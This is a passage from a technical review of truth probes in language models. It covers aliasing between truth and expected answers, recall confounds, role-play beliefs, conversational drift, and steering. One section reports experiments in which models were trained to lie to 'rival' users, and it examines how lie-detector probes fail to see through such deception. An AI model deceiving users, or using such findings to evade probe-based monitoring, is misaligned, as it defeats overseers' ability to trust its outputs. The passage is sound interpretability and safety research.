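where g(x) is the attribute that the network has memorised for x, x′ here stands for the subject to which y really belongs, and the coefficients are positive. If y is the right attribute, then x′ is the same as x and g(x) is the same as y, so the terms cancel in pairs. With every coefficient equal to 1, the vector's squared length is 4 for a false pair and 0 for a true one. The network then rescales all its activations to the same length. After a true pair there is less to shrink, so the rest of the activation comes out larger and the prediction of the next attribute is more confident. The same rescaling makes true and false pairs separable along a line.

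In this network, the truth direction measures whether the attribute in the text matches the one in memory. Ravfogel and colleagues define the true attribute as the one that appears frequently in training, so a common error would count as true.

The account depends on false statements clustering in real text, and there is little direct evidence that they do. Ravfogel and colleagues used a collection of news articles in which annotators had labelled 2.1% of event mentions as certainly false. Two mentions in the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. But labels of this type record whether an article presents an event as having happened. If an article accurately reported that nobody was injured, the injury would be labelled false, so the clustering may have little to do with unreliable articles.

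Their experiments on Llama 3 8B are more persuasive. Putting two false sentences before a statement, instead of two true ones, cut the probability of the correct final word by a factor of 4.55. Adding the difference between the average true and average false activations at one middle layer tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences. A real model's predictions therefore depend on whether the preceding text is true, and the direction that separates true from false statements seems to be involved.

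### The claim or the text around it

A direction that forms for this reason could mark whether the present claim is true, or whether the text is reliable, which is what helps to predict the next words. In the toy data these always match, because the two pairs in an example are either both true or both false. They differ when a careful author makes a mistake or an unreliable author gets something right.

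Bao and colleagues put five solved exam questions before the one that the probe had to judge, and in one version the last three had wrong answers. The probes' results were almost the same as when all five answers were right, so the probes seem to have responded to the final answer and not to the reliability of the text before it. However, three wrong answers are a fairly mild sign of an unreliable source.

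In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and tested eight existing probes on them. Many probes failed, and the failures were worst when the right and wrong answers came from the same character. A probe that mainly detects an unreliable speaker would fail in this way, because it can score well by telling a conspiracy theorist from an ordinary assistant, but that distinction doesn't help when the speaker stays the same. Such a probe would also pass most of the older tests, in which each statement stands alone. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that probes need training data in which truth varies independently of the things that usually go with it.

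## Tests that separate truth from what usually goes with it

Researchers fit a probe using only activations and labels. If a rival property, such as being the answer the user expects, has the same value as truth on every training example, both properties give the same labels and therefore the same probe. New test examples can't distinguish the two properties if they agree there as well. A probe can therefore count as a measure of truth only if the data include examples where truth and its rivals disagree. Such examples can push the fit towards truth during training and reveal which property the probe follows during testing.

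Separating truth from each property that usually goes with it requires a different kind of test sentence, one in which that property and truth disagree. Negated sentences separate truth from word association, but not from the expected answer, ease of recall or the speaker's views.

### The expected answer

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, separated truth from the expected answer with a game. The system prompt gives the model a secret value, such as an access flag set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with one of two letters, and the prompt assigns new letters to 0 and 1 on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by detecting a particular letter.

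| User | True value | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

On the ally trials, the last two columns are the same, so a probe trained on these trials to predict the truth is also a probe for the prescribed answer, with the same weights and scores. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

The two names make opposite predictions on rival trials. Let s₁ be the probe's score on a random rival trial where the true value is 1, and s₀ its score on one where the true value is 0. As a truth probe, it should give the first trial the higher score, so

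AUROC for truth = P(s₁ > s₀).

For the prescribed answer, the positive cases are the trials where the true value is 0, so

AUROC for the prescribed answer = P(s₀ > s₁).

The two AUROCs always sum to 1, whatever the activations contain, because in each comparison either one score is higher or the two tie and each gets half. Jayabahu confirmed this for 751 combinations of experiment and layer, but that only checks the code.

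A probe that scores 0.1 for truth on rival trials therefore scores 0.9 for the prescribed answer. A probe that had followed the prescribed answer all along would get the same scores, so the low truth score alone doesn't show that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. Jayabahu cites two earlier studies that reported probe scores of about 0.37 on deceptive models, but doesn't show that aliasing explains those scores.

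To see how low the score could go, Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. Over three training runs, truth probes fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer. Probes fitted on ally and rival trials together, with the true value as the label throughout, scored 1.000 on the same activations in all three runs. In four other reward-trained models that reliably lied only to rivals, the ally-fitted probes scored at most 0.056 and the mixed probes scored 1.000.

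The mixed probes had about 700 training examples and the others had about 350, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. The experiment therefore can't show how much the extra data contributed, although another 350 ally trials would probably not have closed the gap, since no ally trial distinguishes the two labels. The mixed probe is not simply the first probe reversed, because their cosine similarity at the final layer was about 0.5, whereas a reversed probe would have a similarity of −1. Jayabahu did not keep the mixed probes' scores on held-out ally trials, so there is no direct confirmation that one probe works for both kinds of user.

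The probe's results depended heavily on the layer. In the trained Gemma model, the ally-fitted probe still ranked rival trials correctly at layer 16 of 42. In one run, its score fell from 0.354 at layer 26 to 0.008 at layer 27. A model must have the true value before it can reverse it, so the probe may pick up that value in the middle layers and the answer the model is about to give in later layers.

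Some probes fitted on ally trials did not reverse. Two models had learned to give every rival the same answer whatever the true value, and their probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. The argument from labels therefore shows only that ally trials can't determine which property a probe will follow. When a model plays the game perfectly, the prescribed answer is also the answer it is about to give, so a reversed probe could be following either.

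Aliasing can also create differences between prompts. Jayabahu wrote fifteen versions of the instruction on how to treat rivals and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B, with no further training. When Jayabahu fitted a separate probe to the ally trials for each version, the truth scores on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, fitted under one reference version and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other fourteen. For one version, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. The model and its activations were the same, so the difference came from the probe. Someone who saw only the refitted scores could have concluded that this wording made the model conceal the truth.

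Freezing a probe can be the worse choice. In another version of the game, the model has to work out the value because the prompt doesn't state it. Probes frozen on the original game scored as low as 0.282 on this version, while new probes reached 1.000.

That version also addresses the main weakness of the original game, where the prompt states the fact and a probe that recovers it may be reading a retained copy of the prompt. In the harder version, the prompt might say that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the overflow bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. The bit is therefore 0, which the prompt doesn't state. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, a mixed probe could read a stated value by layer 4, but for the harder version it stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. This is evidence against simple copying. But the model lied to rivals only about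 55% of the time and gave allies the right answer only 73% of the time, and three attempts to train a reliable deceiver on this version failed. The most striking result, 0.006 against 1.000, therefore still applies only to facts stated in the prompt.

The queues provide a second case of aliasing. If the rule is always "more than", the bit is 1 exactly when the first number is larger, so a probe can track the comparison alone. Jayabahu fitted a probe on such prompts and tested it with the rule reversed. It scored 0.000 at layers 16 and 20 but 0.939 at layer 28, apparently because the deeper activations reflect the result of applying the rule.

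Lie detectors can have the same fault. A common way to train one is to give a model an honest instruction and a deceptive one, and to label the activations by instruction. "Told to lie" and "lying" then agree on a fraction

γ = ½[(1 − d_h) + d_d]

of the examples, where d_h and d_d are the rates at which the model lies under the honest and the deceptive instruction. A perfectly obedient model gives γ = 1, so nothing in the data separates lying from having been told to lie. In Jayabahu's game, Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so γ was 0.785 and about a fifth of the examples could separate the two. Researchers can calculate γ without training a probe, and it would be sensible to report it for any detector built this way.

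Jayabahu also tried steering, with mostly null results. In the trained Gemma model, adding the mixed probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful, even when the added vector was 1.35 times as long as a typical activation. In a version that had only been given instructions, the ally-fitted direction moved the answers much more than the mixed one did, although it was the worse measure of truth. Each test pushed every trial the same way, so a change could reflect a general bias towards answering "1". Removing the direction didn't settle the question either, because a new probe could still recover the value afterwards. Jayabahu's results are therefore about measurement and leave open whether the model uses the direction.

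Mixed fitting also has a practical drawback, because it requires correctly labeled examples of deception, which a developer won't have for a model that has never visibly lied.

### Recall

Truth is harder to separate from recall, because a model usually gets an answer right by recalling a fact. The useful test cases are false answers that the model recalls as readily as true ones.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, looked for such answers among 12,293 prompts about people, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". They marked each answer right or wrong, then tested how much it depended on the person. To do this, they blocked attention from the person's name to the later positions and compared the model's output probabilities before (P) and after (Q). Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

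JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½(P + Q),

where KL(P ‖ M) is the extra prediction loss from using M when the real distribution is P. The divergence is zero if blocking the name changes nothing, and grows as the probabilities move apart. Cheang and colleagues took the average divergence for correct answers as a threshold. They called a wrong answer above it an associated hallucination and a wrong answer below it an unassociated one.

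Cheang and colleagues use the example of Barack Obama, whose name often occurs near "Chicago". A model could use that link to complete "Barack Obama taught law in the city of" correctly, but also to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", when the right answer is Honolulu. Blocking Obama's name would remove the link and change both predictions, so the false answer would count as associated. If the model completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", it may have no information about her and be choosing a plausible city. Blocking her name should then make little difference, so the answer would count as unassociated. (Cheang and colleagues' own version of the true sentence wrongly has Obama studying in Chicago. He studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.) The prompts in their experiments covered only fathers, mothers, spouses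 and dates of birth.

LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Mistral-7B had a similar split. For each kind of error, Cheang and colleagues tested how well several signals separated it from correct answers. The probes had 1,000 training examples of each class, and the test sets had 200 of each. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA:

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
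|---|---|---|
| Activations at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The bottom row uses no information from the network, yet it detects unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes do. A detector that scores around 0.9 on these errors may therefore have learned little more than whether the person is famous, much as the "known entity" features respond to a familiar name. Fame does not help detect associated errors, which are mostly about famous people. Associated errors made up 14% of answers about the most-viewed people and 1% of answers about the least-viewed.

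Cheang and colleagues got similar results when they fine-tuned LLaMA to decline 1,000 prompts that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 that it had got right. The model then declined 82% of new prompts that had produced unassociated errors. It declined 28% of those that had produced associated errors, close to the 29.5% it declined among those it had answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new prompts of that kind.

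Part of this result follows from how the errors were sorted. An error counts as associated if it depends on the person's name at least as much as the average correct answer does, and all other errors go in the second group. Any signal that reflects this dependence will therefore tend to detect the second group more easily. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to attention and offer other interventions as independent support. For example, corrupting the activations at the name or at the last token also affected correct answers and associated errors in similar ways. But those activations are part of the same route from the name to the answer, so the support is not fully independent.

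The method doesn't rule out a separate truth signal. If the model had one at these positions, it could still have distinguished "Chicago" as a birthplace from "Chicago" as a workplace, however similarly it produced the two answers. The sorting acts as a rough control for recall, and with it the best score fell from 0.93 to 0.69. Even the 0.69 is hard to interpret. Every associated error lies above the average dependence for correct answers, while many correct answers lie below it, so a probe could use the remaining difference in dependence without responding to truth. Matching each error to a correct answer with the same divergence would be a better test. The last-token probe also read only the final layer, and a probe on a layer nearer the middle might have done better.

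"Truth probe" covers two different tasks here. Cheang and colleagues tried to judge the answers a model gives, whereas Marks and Tegmark labelled complete statements that the model read. A model might detect that a claim is false after reading it in full, yet have no usable signal of an error while recalling an answer. The low scores for associated errors therefore don't refute the results on complete statements, but they make it risky to apply such a probe to a model's own answers, where the most important errors may come from recall.

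### The beliefs of a character

A probe could also track what the current speaker would accept as true. This rarely differs from the truth when the speaker is a modern assistant, but often does when it is a historical character. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play fifteen historical characters, ten of them real people such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie. For each character, they compared false statements the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, with false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. A probe that tracks truth should score both kinds alike, while one that tracks the speaker's beliefs should score the first kind higher.

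The probe was trained on Marks and Tegmark's statements. In Llama 3.3 70B, a system prompt was enough to make the model identify itself as the character every time, but the probe's scores for the character's false beliefs did not reach the range of true statements. Scores fell for all kinds of statement, including true ones, perhaps because the probe had learned from plain text without a chat format. At one layer, scores for the character's false beliefs fell by 0.91 on the probe's raw scale, compared with 1.88 for falsehoods the character would have rejected. The false beliefs fell less for all fifteen characters.

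Some of that difference does not depend on the character. In a version without a system prompt, Sturgeon and colleagues put 32 questions and answers about the character's life before each statement, which gave a difference of 0.88 in Llama. The same number of exchanges about other characters' lives gave 0.67, and encyclopedia facts on unrelated subjects gave 0.33. More than a third of the difference in Llama thus appears without any historical character in the text. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only the questions and answers about the character's own life produced a positive difference.

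Sturgeon and colleagues then compared three ways of training Llama further. The mildest was fine-tuning on 300 replies in character. The second, Open Character Training, uses a written description of the character's outlook and a much longer procedure. The third produces emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful replies, such as bad medical advice, makes a model express harmful views on many subjects. For these comparisons, they rescaled the probe so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one 1. They also had each model assert a false claim, then either challenged the claim or asked a question whose answer depended on it.

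| Training | Rise in probe score | Claims defended | Claims used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows don't measure exactly the same thing. The first two concern the beliefs of historical characters. In the third, the rise is for statements that deny atrocities or praise the people behind them, while the other columns average over thirteen kinds of statement. The figure for character training also depends on the layer, and was 0.20 at a later one. Even so, the second and third methods produced similar behaviour under challenge but quite different probe scores, while the first made the model talk like Darwin but not defend his beliefs. The probe score alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model defends a claim, but the two are related. Models trained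 on replies in character had about a 27% chance of defending a claim with a probe score one standard deviation above average, and a 7% chance of defending one with a score one standard deviation below.

Sturgeon and colleagues retrained the probe on each model whose weights they had changed, so the problem of refitted probes applies here too. As a check, they also applied the original probe. For emergent misalignment, it showed a rise at least as large as the retrained probe did. For character training, it confirmed the rise in false beliefs, but not the retrained probe's finding that modern truths the character would have rejected scored lower. The truth direction had changed substantially during character training, with an average cosine similarity of 0.40 to the original. Behaviour supports the retrained probe, since the character-trained models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points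 more often than before.

### Answers that persist in a conversation

Conversation can change a probe's reading without any change of character. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked open models short factual questions and then sent a second message. On 200 trivia questions, Qwen2.5-7B corrected none of its wrong answers when asked to answer again, two when told it was right, and 65 when told the right answer. A plausible wrong answer, stated without any criticism, replaced 77 correct ones. The model mostly followed whatever answer the user supplied, true or false. Approval alone changed little, but when the user objected without offering another answer, 71 correct answers became wrong and only 12 wrong ones became correct.

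Tran trained a probe to predict whether the model's first answers were correct, froze it, and applied it to the second answers. When the user supplied the right answer and the model adopted it, the probe's estimated probability of a correct answer rose by 0.64. When the user talked the model out of a correct answer, the estimate fell by 0.35. A truth probe's estimate should change in both these ways. But in 81 cases the model was simply asked again and was wrong both times, and the estimate still rose by an average of 0.38. The model repeated exactly the same answer in 67 of these cases.

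Much of the evidence for this effect came from questions that were also in the probe's training data. On those questions, the probe's score rose for wrong answers that the model kept, and this happened in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. A probe that fits its training data almost perfectly gives the wrong first answers probabilities near zero, so almost any change in the activations can raise them. Tran therefore repeated the analysis on questions that the probe had not seen. The score still rose by 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B and by 0.20 in Llama-3-8B. The rise did not persist in the other four models, and the score fell in two of them.

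Tran concludes that the probe in Qwen2.5-7B tracks the answer the model keeps rather than truth. It seems to track a mixture of the two, because the probe's score moved in the right direction when the answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. But truth can't explain why the score also rose when the model repeated a wrong answer after being asked again. When asked whether its answer was true, the model gave "true" a probability only 0.012 higher on average for these repeated errors. If the probe and this self-assessment both measured one underlying belief, they ought to have moved together. Tran did not steer the model, so the association between the probe and the retained answer may not be causal.

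Longer conversations can have larger effects. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that, during role-play conversations, directions for factuality reversed on questions related to the conversation but stayed roughly stable on general questions. Replaying a script written by a different model produced similar changes, so the effect doesn't require the model to have written the conversation itself.

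### Stance or belief

If a truth probe's reading changes during a conversation, the probe might be tracking the model's beliefs, which new text can change just as testimony changes a person's. Or it might be tracking a stance, meaning what the text so far commits the speaker to. The change alone doesn't show which one the probe is tracking.

The conversation experiments fit a stance better than a belief. Repeating a question provides no evidence for the model's first answer, so it gives the model no reason to become more confident in that answer. Replaying a role-play script gives it no good reason to revise its view of the facts either. A language model may treat any text in its context as evidence and have beliefs that change easily, but a belief that reverses whenever the role in the text changes would be hard to tell apart from a stance and of little use for checking the model's answers.

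Evidence from role-play prompts points the other way. If the probe tracked the character's views, it should have classified claims about the aether as true when the model spoke as Darwin, and given lower scores to modern truths that the character would reject. Sturgeon and colleagues found only a small relative shift for the aether claims and no significant effect for the modern truths, although the true statements in the latter comparison were not closely matched by topic. They also trained a probe for what the character would endorse, which separated falsehoods the character would believe from other falsehoods with 95% accuracy, along a direction almost at right angles to the truth direction. In that model, at least, the signal for truth is distinct from the signal for the character's opinion.

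These results may be compatible, because the probe may respond more to what the speaker has already said on a subject than to the role itself. A long conversation or a repeated answer contains earlier assertions, while the system prompt describing Darwin and the exchanges about his life assert nothing about the aether. One could test this by having the model defend the aether for several turns and scoring the claim after each one. If the score rose only after the claim had appeared in the conversation, that would support this explanation.

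The probes also had different training data. Sturgeon and colleagues trained theirs on plain statements of fact, while Tran used the model's own correct and incorrect answers. Cheang and colleagues' results suggest that a probe trained like Tran's would largely learn to recognise recall. An answer that is already in the conversation is easy to reproduce, which might be enough to raise the probe's score. Tran found that the model gave repeated answers a higher probability, but among the errors that stayed wrong, the rise in probability was only weakly related to the rise in the probe's score, so ease of repetition is at most part of the explanation.

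The evidence so far favours belief over stance only for short role-play prompts and probes trained on plain statements. For a probe reading taken mid-conversation, it is safer to assume stance. Jayabahu's remedy could be extended to this problem, since Sturgeon and colleagues already have true and false statements that each character would accept, and others that the character would reject. A probe trained on all four kinds while the model is in character could not score well by following the character's opinions alone.

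## Whether the model uses the truth signal when it answers

A probe can read any information in a model's activations, including information that no later layer uses. Another small network might have one coordinate for truth and one for word association, each either 1 or −1. If its score for "yes" is three times the association coordinate, a probe can read the truth coordinate even though it has no effect on the answer.

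On simple statements the two coordinates agree, with true statements at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1), so the difference in means is (2, 2). Adding (2, 2) to a false statement moves it to (1, 1) and changes the score from −3 to 3, so the network answers "yes". This steering works only through word association. A probe trained on statements that separate the two properties would find (2, 0), which is a better measure of truth, but adding it would not change the score.

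### Adding and removing a direction

Steering replaces an activation h with

h′ = h + αŵ,

where ŵ is the truth direction scaled to length 1 and α sets the strength and sign. If the answer changes, the later layers respond to something along ŵ. Removal replaces h with

h′ = h − (ŵ·h)ŵ,

which gives every text the same reading along ŵ. If the answers then get worse, the model was relying on something along ŵ before anyone intervened. This is closer to what "use" means, because steering can push an activation much further along ŵ than it would ever go by itself.

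Both tests need controls, since a large enough change in any direction will disrupt a network. Some researchers use random vectors of the same length, and others, like Cox and colleagues, also make them orthogonal to ŵ. In practice the two are almost the same, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is already nearly orthogonal to ŵ. In Qwen2-7B, whose activation vectors have 3,584 numbers, the cosine similarity is typically only about 0.02. If ŵ has a larger effect than both controls, the later layers do respond to it. But because neither control represents anything in particular, ŵ could still be a direction for confidence or for a formal tone. Ruling those out would take control directions for confidence and tone.

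### Judging a statement and answering a question

Marks and Tegmark's interventions changed whether a model labeled a complete statement true or false when prompted to judge it. Making the model's own answers more accurate is a harder test. Jayabahu tried this on a model trained to deceive, and almost none of its answers became truthful.

Steering adds the same vector whatever answer the model is about to give. If the direction marks a candidate answer as true, steering marks wrong candidates as true as well, so it doesn't favour the right one. If the model uses the signal to correct its own mistakes, steering towards "true" might even prevent corrections. Accuracy should rise only if the direction has some other role. In Ravfogel and colleagues' account, for example, the direction marks the text so far as true, and the model then gives more probability to a true continuation. A failure to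 improve answers is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use its truth signal, and a success may show that the signal concerns the text as a whole.

### One probe and three tests

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) looked for a probe that works on new statements about the subject it was trained on, carries over to other subjects and identifies a direction that affects the model's output. They tested 16 open models with about 3 to 15 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words, including negated statements. They also wrote statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a model should treat as neither true nor false.

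Their own probe, sAwMIL, reads the activations at every token, not just the last one. To find a direction for "true", they first fit a classifier that treats each statement as a bag of tokens and assumes that at least one token in a true statement carries the signal. They then label as positive the highest-scoring tokens in the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", and label all other tokens as negative. Finally, they fit an ordinary linear classifier to these labels. They repeat the procedure for "false" and "neither" and combine the three results.

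For the causal test, they stopped each statement just before the word that completes it and pushed the activation there along the direction, once forwards and once backwards. They recorded the change Δ in the log-probability of the correct completion and of a random sequence of tokens of the same length. The effect specific to the correct completion is

β₃ = (Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ for the correct completion) − (Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ for the random one).

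As a hypothetical example, if the two pushes changed the correct completion by +0.5 and −0.3 (a difference of 0.8) and the random one by +0.1 and −0.1 (a difference of 0.2), β₃ would be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. To compare models, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad divided β₃ by the residual standard deviation and took the absolute value.

At the greatest strength, the average over 48 combinations of model and dataset was 0.439 for sAwMIL and 0.155 for the difference in means. A third probe, TTPD, which models truth separately from whether a statement is negated, scored 0.411. But TTPD was much worse than sAwMIL at classifying statements, especially on new subjects, so only sAwMIL passed all three tests. The low score for the difference in means is surprising because that direction changed verdicts more than the others in Marks and Tegmark's experiments. The best direction for changing a verdict may not be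 the best for changing a completion, but the results may also differ because the two studies used different models and intervened at different points in the text.

This is some of the best evidence that a general truth direction affects what a model writes, but the random control is weak. "Latvia" is usually the model's first choice, so a push that made the model more confident in whatever it was about to write would also raise "Latvia" relative to random tokens. Comparing "Latvia" with "Estonia" would be a harder test, and prompts where the model's first choice is wrong would be the most informative. The absolute value also hides whether pushing towards "true" made the correct completion more or less likely.

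The directions that sAwMIL found for "true" and "false" were nearly independent rather than opposite. They scored 1.93 on a measure that is 1 when two directions lie on one line and 2 when they are fully independent. Pushing a model's activations away from "true" is therefore not the same as pushing them towards "false", and it might instead make a claim look unfamiliar.

### Steering answers about misconceptions

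TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that people often answer with a misconception. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used it to test whether steering improves a model's own answers. For each of six models, they used right and wrong answers to 200 of the questions to fit a direction, then added it at every token while the model answered the other 617. The strength ranged from −5 to 5, where each unit was 5% of the average length of an activation vector. The table shows how many percentage points the error rate fell between the strongest push away from "correct" and the strongest push towards it. Negative numbers mean it rose.

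| Model | Error rate without steering | Learned direction | Random control | Orthogonal control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 56% | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 72% | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 65% | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59% | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 57% | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The learned direction reduced errors in all six models, and in five of them it had a clearly larger effect than the controls. The result for Gemma is doubtful because both controls changed its error rate by more than the learned direction did. The reported effects are also larger than the improvement a user would see, because they compare two extremes of steering. Qwen2-7B's error rate was 61% when steered at −5 and 52% at 5, but steering lowered it by only about four points compared with the ordinary model.

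The main weakness is the scoring, in which Cho and colleagues counted an answer as right if it shared more tokens with the reference list of right answers than with the list of wrong ones. The right answer to a question about a misconception often denies something, so steering the model towards caution or denial could raise the score without making the model more responsive to the facts. A change in length or format could do the same. In a separate check on 300 freely written answers, this scoring agreed poorly with a language model judge. Cho and colleagues therefore declined to report how well their probe detects errors in such answers, but the steering results depend on the same kind of scoring.

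Researchers could avoid this problem by using multiple-choice questions, which they can score exactly. Cho and colleagues used them to test detection but not steering. On common-sense questions, their detector separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.957 when the researchers supplied the answers, but only 0.688 when Qwen2-7B chose them. The signal is evidently much weaker, or different, when the model chooses its own answers.

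The direction may only separate popular misconceptions from their corrections, rather than track truth in general. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had an average AUROC between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other question sets, depending on the model, and Cho and colleagues did not test whether steering carries over to other questions.

Cho and colleagues describe the direction as both necessary and effective, but their removal test measured only whether a probe could still detect correct answers. In five models, removal reduced the probe's AUROC to about 0.5, so it erased the information that a linear probe could use. Showing that the model's answers depend on this information would require testing how the model answers questions after the information is removed.

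### Features that predict when an answer will be right

Another way to study whether a model uses the truth signal is to start from features that drive its answers and test whether they also predict which answers are right. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, mainly with Llama-3-8B on five tasks. In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price is between two given amounts, and in another it has to continue a sentence with the right one of two names.

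For each task, they began with a simple causal account of how a model could solve it, then looked for the part of the activations that plays each role. To find it, they swapped candidate parts between prompts and chose the one for which the output changed as the account predicted. Call this part V and the rest of the activations B. For a new prompt, they copied V into several prompts that the model was known to answer correctly, and measured how strongly the model still gave the answer it had given to the new prompt:

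P(Y | V) = average over B of P(Y | V, B).

If the answer survives the change of background, it probably came from the usual mechanism. If it doesn't, something irrelevant, such as an unfamiliar currency sign, may have affected it. Huang and colleagues call this counterfactual simulation. They compared it with the model's confidence and with an ordinary probe for correctness, after altering the prompts in ways that made the model less accurate. These are the AUROCs for four of the ten changes, with the best version of each method:

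| Task | Change to the prompt | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence | Probe at the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range | New currency format | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Choosing a name | New language | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Recalling facts | New language | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Exam questions | Added distractor | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten prompt changes and improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Many parts of the network predicted correctness on familiar prompts, but few still did after the prompts changed, and those few were the parts that had a causal effect on the answer. This makes sense because a feature that accompanies right answers on familiar prompts without causing them can stop doing so when the prompts change.

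Some early-layer representations strongly affected the answer but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly. The method also depends on knowing how the model solves the task. Huang and colleagues had only a rough account of this for exam questions, which cover many subjects, and on familiar prompts the method predicted correctness slightly worse than confidence did.

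None of these features is a truth signal. In the price task, V might represent whether the item is within the range, and in the recall task it might identify a country. The experiments show that an answer is more likely to be right when it comes from a mechanism that usually works. Relying on such a mechanism may be nearly as good as tracking the truth for arithmetic or price comparisons, but not for isolated facts, because the same mechanism would also produce a firmly stored falsehood.

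When several probes are equally accurate, these results give researchers a reason to prefer one whose direction affects the output. TTPD had a large effect but carried over poorly to new subjects. This may not contradict the results, because Huang and colleagues changed only the prompts and kept the task the same, while Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad moved probes from cities to medicines. A model could well use different directions for the two subjects.

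### Signals that predict success but don't produce it

Two studies found signals that predicted whether a model's reasoning would succeed, but could not use them to make it succeed more often. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) studied a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. Kirin trained a probe on the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning about logic puzzles, using only replies that had not yet stated an answer. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. Differences in puzzle difficulty explain part of this result, but not all of it. On another set of puzzles, Kirin paired a right and a wrong answer that the model had given to the same question, and the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs.

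Kirin then tried to improve the model's answers with seven kinds of steering direction:

- the weights of a probe;
- the difference between the average activations of successful and unsuccessful answers;
- a rescaled version of the probe direction;
- the gradient of a probe's score, which is the direction that raises the score fastest;
- the output of a small added network derived from a classifier;
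- the output of a small network trained to make the correct answer more likely;
- the output of a small network trained by reinforcement learning.

None of them consistently improved the answers. The last one raised the reward during training, but on 12 new tasks with four attempts each, the model succeeded 23 times out of 48 (47.9%), against 22 (45.8%) with a random direction and 21 (43.8%) with no steering.

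This null result has at least three possible explanations. The model may not use the signal, the researcher may have chosen the wrong direction or the wrong place to add it, or the steering may have been too weak. When a direction is removed instead, back-up routes can hide the effect. Kirin's experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. Some tests used only six tasks, the steering strengths were very small, and the directions came from older probes rather than the one that predicted success from the first 48 tokens. Kirin states that its results don't show that every method would fail.

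Even the successful probe may have picked up only signs that the model was about to answer too hastily. It ranked the pair correctly 76% of the time when the model would state the wrong answer sooner, but only 52% of the time otherwise. A fine-tuned language model that read only the text of the puzzle and the same 48 tokens ranked such pairs about as well, so the ranking didn't require access to the activations. Intervening on a sign of haste might slow the model down, but it wouldn't supply a missing step in a proof.

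In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) searched a much smaller model much more thoroughly. They trained a transformer with 3 million parameters to play a game of combining six numbers to reach a target, for instance 10 × 50 − 75 = 425. The model writes out each step and can go back when it reaches a dead end. A computer can check whether the target is still reachable from any position, so every step has an exact label. The model solved 71% of the problems. Probes predicted whether it would succeed better than chance from early in its text, and reached an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end.

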